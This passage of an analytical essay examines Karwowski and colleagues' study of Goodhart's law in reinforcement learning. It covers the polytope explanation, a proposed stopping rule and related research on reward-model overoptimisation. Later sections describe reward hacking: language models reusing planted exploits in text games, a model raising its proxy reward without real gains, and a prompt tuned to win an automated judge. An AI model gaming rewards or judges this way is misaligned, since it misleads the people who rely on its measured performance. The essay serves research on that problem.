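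Karwowski and colleagues apply the opposite standard to determinism, which is how predictable the next state is. They write that it plays no apparent role, but the printed p-value is 0.001, which most researchers would call significant. Their verdict may still be right, because allowing for the groups of ten could raise the p-value to 0.30. But it's unclear what they varied. They say they measured determinism by the entropy of the transitions, which averages between about 1.7 and 3.7 for random transitions among 8 to 64 states. The confidence intervals imply typical values near 0.003, so either the environments were almost deterministic or the plot uses some other scale.

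The number of states had no significant effect in the first dataset (p = 0.41) or in a repeat with larger environments (p = 0.26). Karwowski and colleagues take this as a sign that Goodhart's law will still matter in more realistic problems, but the evidence for that is thin. In the repeat, the confidence interval for the effect of 1,000 additional states runs from a fall of 0.008 in NDH to a rise of 0.002. The fitted line starts at only 0.020, so the data can't rule out a fall of 40%, even before any allowance for the groups of ten.

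The datasets also give different averages for the standard population. At γ = 0.9, the discount-factor line gives an average NDH of 0.0095. At 36 states, the middle of the standard range, the first line for the number of states gives 0.027. Both figures should describe roughly the same problems, so something else probably differed between the datasets, which makes comparisons within a dataset safer than comparisons across them.

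The sparsity result is the hardest to interpret. In the main experiment, σ is the fraction of reward values set to zero, but the standard population in the second experiment has σ = 1, which by that definition would make every reward zero and leave nothing to optimise. Karwowski and colleagues may have switched to counting the fraction of values kept. If the sparsity plot uses that definition, the negative correlation means that rewards with more zeros produce larger drops. If it uses the original definition, rewards with more zeros produce smaller drops.

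One comparison weakly supports the original definition. The standard population must have kept its rewards, and its average NDH on the discount-factor line is 0.0095. The average on the sparsity line is 0.0094 at σ = 0 and 0.0024 at σ = 1, so σ = 0 looks like the setting with no zeros. Given the mismatch between the other datasets, though, this agreement could be a coincidence. Only checking the code or rerunning the experiment would settle the direction of the effect.

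## Why some runs drop, and whether the result carries over to larger systems

The projected angle predicted the size of the drop in true reward better than any other parameter. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with a geometric picture of all possible policies. The same picture shows why the true reward never drops in many runs, and it leads to a rule for when to stop optimising.

### A path that turns at the boundary

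The occupancy measure of each policy can be treated as a point. Together the points fill a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents, like a triangle or a cube but usually with many more dimensions. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Return is a weighted sum of occupancy frequencies, so it is linear on the polytope for every reward. For a given reward, return therefore rises fastest in the same direction at every interior point, which is the direction of the reward's projected vector MR.

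Suppose an optimiser starts inside the polytope and uses steepest ascent, always moving in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. At first it moves straight along the projected proxy, and the true return also rises if the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees. Eventually it reaches a face, where the probability of some action has fallen to zero. It must then turn and follow the face, and from there the true return may rise or fall.

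In the three-action example the polytope is a triangle with one corner per action. The proxy pays (1, 0.9, 0) for actions A, B and C, and the true reward is (0.5, 1, 0). From the centre, the path runs straight to (0.526, 0.474, 0), where C has disappeared and the true return has risen from 0.5 to 0.737. It then follows the edge to A, where the true return is back at 0.5. By the time of the turn, the optimiser has made 87% of its total gain in proxy return. The remaining 13% costs the whole gain in true return. (The softmax path from the first section curves through the interior to the same corner, so its peak is lower, at about 0.69.)

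The direction of the turn depends on which way the proxy leans from the perpendicular to the edge between A and B. The proxy leans 5 degrees towards A, so the optimiser goes to A, although the true reward leans 30 degrees towards B and the true return rises in that direction. If the proxy were (0.8, 1, 0), it would lean 11 degrees towards B. The path would then meet the edge at a true return of 0.778, and the return would rise from there to 1.

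A turn onto a face can lower the true return only if the angle between the two rewards exceeds the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to that face. A proxy closer to the true reward meets this condition at fewer faces, so it causes fewer drops. But meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a drop. With the proxy (0.8, 1, 0), the rewards are 19 degrees apart and the proxy is 11 degrees from the perpendicular, yet the true return keeps rising because both rewards lean away from the perpendicular in the same direction.

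In larger problems the feasible region has many faces, so the optimiser's path can turn many times. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. If a later segment were steeper, the optimiser could have cut the corner, because the region is convex and contains the straight line between any two of its points. Later segments therefore run at wider angles to the proxy, which leaves more room for the true return to fall.

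Karwowski and colleagues illustrate the explanation with a problem that has two states and two actions, so its polytope is a quadrilateral. They optimise two proxies, R₁ and R₂, for a true reward R₀, and only R₂ produces a drop. This agrees with the explanation because R₂ is the more distant proxy, although the paper's text mistakenly calls it the closer one. In the appendix's reward tables, every entry of R₁ lies midway between the corresponding entries of R₀ and R₂, up to rounding. Projection preserves midpoints, so R₂ is also farther from R₀ by projected angle.

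### Stopping before any possible fall

The geometry suggests a way to avoid drops without knowing the true reward. Suppose a developer knows only that the projected angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. Karwowski and colleagues' rule is to stop as soon as

cos(angle between the direction of travel and the projected proxy) < sin θ

This happens when the direction of travel is more than 90° − θ away from the proxy. At that point at least one reward within θ of the proxy would fall if optimisation continued, and that reward might be the true one. Under steepest ascent the cosine never increases, so the first such point is also the last safe one. (The printed pseudocode has the inequality reversed: it continues while the cosine is at most sin θ. Run as printed, it would usually stop before taking a step, because the cosine starts at 1.)

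In the three-action example θ is about 35 degrees, so the threshold is 0.58. The cosine is 1 on the way to the edge and falls to 0.09 along it, so the rule stops at the turn, where the true return is the highest on the path. With the proxy (0.8, 1, 0) the threshold is 0.33 and the cosine along the edge is 0.19, so the rule again stops at the turn, even though continuing along the edge would have raised the true return from 0.778 to 1.

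The bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward has to be right. A developer who believed the original proxy was within 5 degrees of the true reward would use a threshold of 0.087. That is just below the cosine along the edge, so the developer would keep optimising to the bad corner.

A commenter on Karwowski and colleagues' blog post guessed that the rule would stop optimisation too early to be useful. The commenter argued that in a Mario game with a proxy reward for moving right, the agent would have to stop before jumping the first pit, because falling in might earn more of the true reward. Another reader replied that a bound on the angle can exclude rewards so opposed to the proxy.

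Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the runs from the main experiment and found that no drops remained. The table shows how much less true reward the rule produced than full optimisation, as a percentage, but they don't define the denominator.

| Environment | Mean loss, Boltzmann | Mean loss, causal entropy | Median loss, Boltzmann | Median loss, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 43.8% | 44.5% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
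| Gridworld, Path | 40.5% | 41.2% | 37.2% | 36.1% |
| Gridworld, Terminal | 31.0% | 28.8% | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| TreeMDP | 21.2% | 20.1% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
| RandomMDP | 10.1% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The mean loss, weighted by the number of runs, was about 26%, but losses were uneven. Half of the RandomMDP runs lost almost nothing, while a quarter lost more than 14%. In Cliff, a quarter of runs lost more than 71%.

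Even the runs that would have dropped usually did worse with the rule. For these runs, Karwowski and colleagues fitted the line

loss = 0.388 − 1.863 × NDH

which reaches zero at an NDH of about 0.21. On average, then, stopping early paid off only when full optimisation would have cost more than a fifth of the return range.

Drops that large were rare. The confidence intervals of the fitted line imply a root-mean-square drop of about 0.09. If the drops follow an exponential distribution, their average is about 0.064, slightly above the two values tried in the previous section. Under that distribution, about 4% of drops, or fewer than 1% of all runs, would exceed 0.21.

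The stopping rule is designed to protect against the worst true reward within θ of the proxy, not to maximise the average. Karwowski and colleagues recommend it where avoiding a drop is essential. They also suggest using the stopping point as a cue to collect more information about the true reward, then continuing with a better proxy. One co-author, replying to comments, described this as the main use of the results. The rule still requires estimates of θ and of the policy's occupancy measure, which are both hard to obtain in a large system.

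### What changes when a neural network learns the policy

The experiment used exact value iteration on at most a few hundred states. A commenter on the blog post warned that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very different, so the result can't directly show that training causes Goodharting in those models. The polytope carries over, since generating text of limited length is also a finite MDP, but a network trained on samples may take a different path through the polytope.

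One difference is the starting point. The guarantee that true return rises at first depends on starting well inside the polytope, as a uniformly random policy does. A pretrained language model gives almost no probability to most strings of words, so it starts close to many of the polytope's faces. In the three-action example, a policy that started with equal probability on A and B and none on C would lose true return from its first step.

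Value iteration also takes every state into account, while a trained agent has to discover high-scoring behaviour. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measures how often language models use exploits planted in text games. In one test, each model played 20 series of ten Wordle games and kept its memory from game to game within a series. Models often needed several games to find the exploit, but once they had used it they almost always used it again. The test doesn't measure how often true reward rises and then falls, but the results suggest that a short training run could look safe because the agent hasn't found the exploit yet.

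The learning method also changes which errors matter. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy gradient, the usual way of training language models by reinforcement learning. In the simplest version of their model, the score that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

(current probability of the output) × (its reward − the average reward)

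A common output of middling quality can therefore gain probability faster than a rare excellent one. In one of their simulations, the best output has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and the rest −1. When the best output starts out rare enough, training on the true rewards shifts probability to the mediocre output and then stalls. Training on a proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre output at −1 leads directly to the best output. The error speeds up learning even though it widens the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

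Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. The correlation between a reward model's ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4, and was sometimes negative. They measured gains, so their results don't show how many runs had passed a peak in true reward. The results still suggest caution about predicting drops in trained networks from the angle alone, which predicted them only weakly even under exact optimisation.

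### Curves from learned reward models

The best-known measurement of the rise and fall of true reward in language models predates Karwowski and colleagues' work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of human judges. They used it to label pairs of responses, then trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They optimised a language model against each proxy, both by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

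They measured optimisation by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. With d as its square root, the gold reward followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it returns to that level at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold rewards.

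Both formulas imply that the gold reward eventually falls whenever β is positive, so they describe where it peaks and how steeply it declines, not how often a fall occurs across different problems. Estimating that frequency would require a population of problems, but the data come from one type of task and one gold model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. This broadens the evidence for the shape of the curve but doesn't provide a frequency.

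Gao and colleagues found that penalising KL divergence acted like early stopping. A stronger penalty halted progress sooner, but the gold reward at any given divergence stayed the same. They cautioned that this could depend on their training settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how the peak gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data raised it by less than the one before. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and trained no policy, so this result too describes reward curves rather than training runs.

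### Why random error need not cause a fall

Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, the expected true reward always rises with the proxy score, though more slowly than the score itself. The drops in these curves therefore require a different kind of error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, identify heavy-tailed error in the proxy reward, where extreme values are not very rare, as one possible cause. A policy can then give a tiny probability to responses whose proxy reward is far too high. This makes its average proxy reward arbitrarily large while its KL divergence from the original model stays close to zero and its true reward is no better than that model's. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty instead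 makes the true reward grow without bound.

These theorems concern extremes and give neither a rate nor a training curve. Kwa and colleagues also examined the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They then searched for text that the models scored too highly. Using the best string 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. They add that error and true reward are probably not independent in practice, so light tails alone don't make a proxy safe.

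The rewards in Karwowski and colleagues' experiments all lie between −5 and 1, which rules out heavy tails in the strict sense. The true reward still fell in some runs, which shows that bounded errors in the proxy are enough to cause a drop when the optimisation path turns away from the true reward.

Recent writers disagree about whether the drop is inevitable. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, survey many cases and curves and call overoptimisation a "structural guarantee" when a simple score stands in for a complex goal. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that an imperfect proxy need not produce any particular curve, because some errors, such as a constant offset, don't change the ranking. Karwowski and colleagues' data support Wahi on this point, since the true reward didn't drop in about four runs in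 five, even at full optimisation pressure.

### Rates and single cases in trained agents

None of the studies of trained systems described here reports a rate comparable to the 19.3%. Such a rate would be the share of training runs, over a defined population of tasks and proxies, in which the true reward peaked and then fell.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, come closest in scale, with 15,247 episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. They measure the rate of hacking across episodes, but an episode can count as hacking without any earlier peak in true reward. Experts labelled only 2,156 episodes. Shihab and colleagues counted each of the other 13,091 as hacking if at least three of their own six detectors agreed, which they acknowledge is circular. They also designed three of the environments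 to provoke hacking, so the overall rate is hard to apply elsewhere.

Karwowski and colleagues cite a study by Pan and colleagues (2021), who wrote proxies by hand for several environments and found that most led to reward hacking. This gives a failure rate across proxies, but because people chose those proxies, it is weak evidence of how often an arbitrary one would fail.

Two cases show that optimising a proxy can fail in ways that NDH doesn't detect. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal reasoning raised its smoothed proxy reward from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calculations, while its true reward stayed near zero. Wahi reports that changing one system's prompt raised its pass rate on an automated judge's test from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change. The optimisation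 achieved nothing useful in either case, but neither would count as Goodharting because the true measure didn't rise and then fall.

The ICLR paper does not link to code, and none of the later studies described here repeats its experiment. Aouad and colleagues cite the polytope explanation but test something else. A useful replication would use the same small environments and reward pairs, train a neural network on each proxy, and measure the true return at regular checkpoints. Running exact value iteration on the same pairs would show how much of any difference in the drop rate comes from the learning method.
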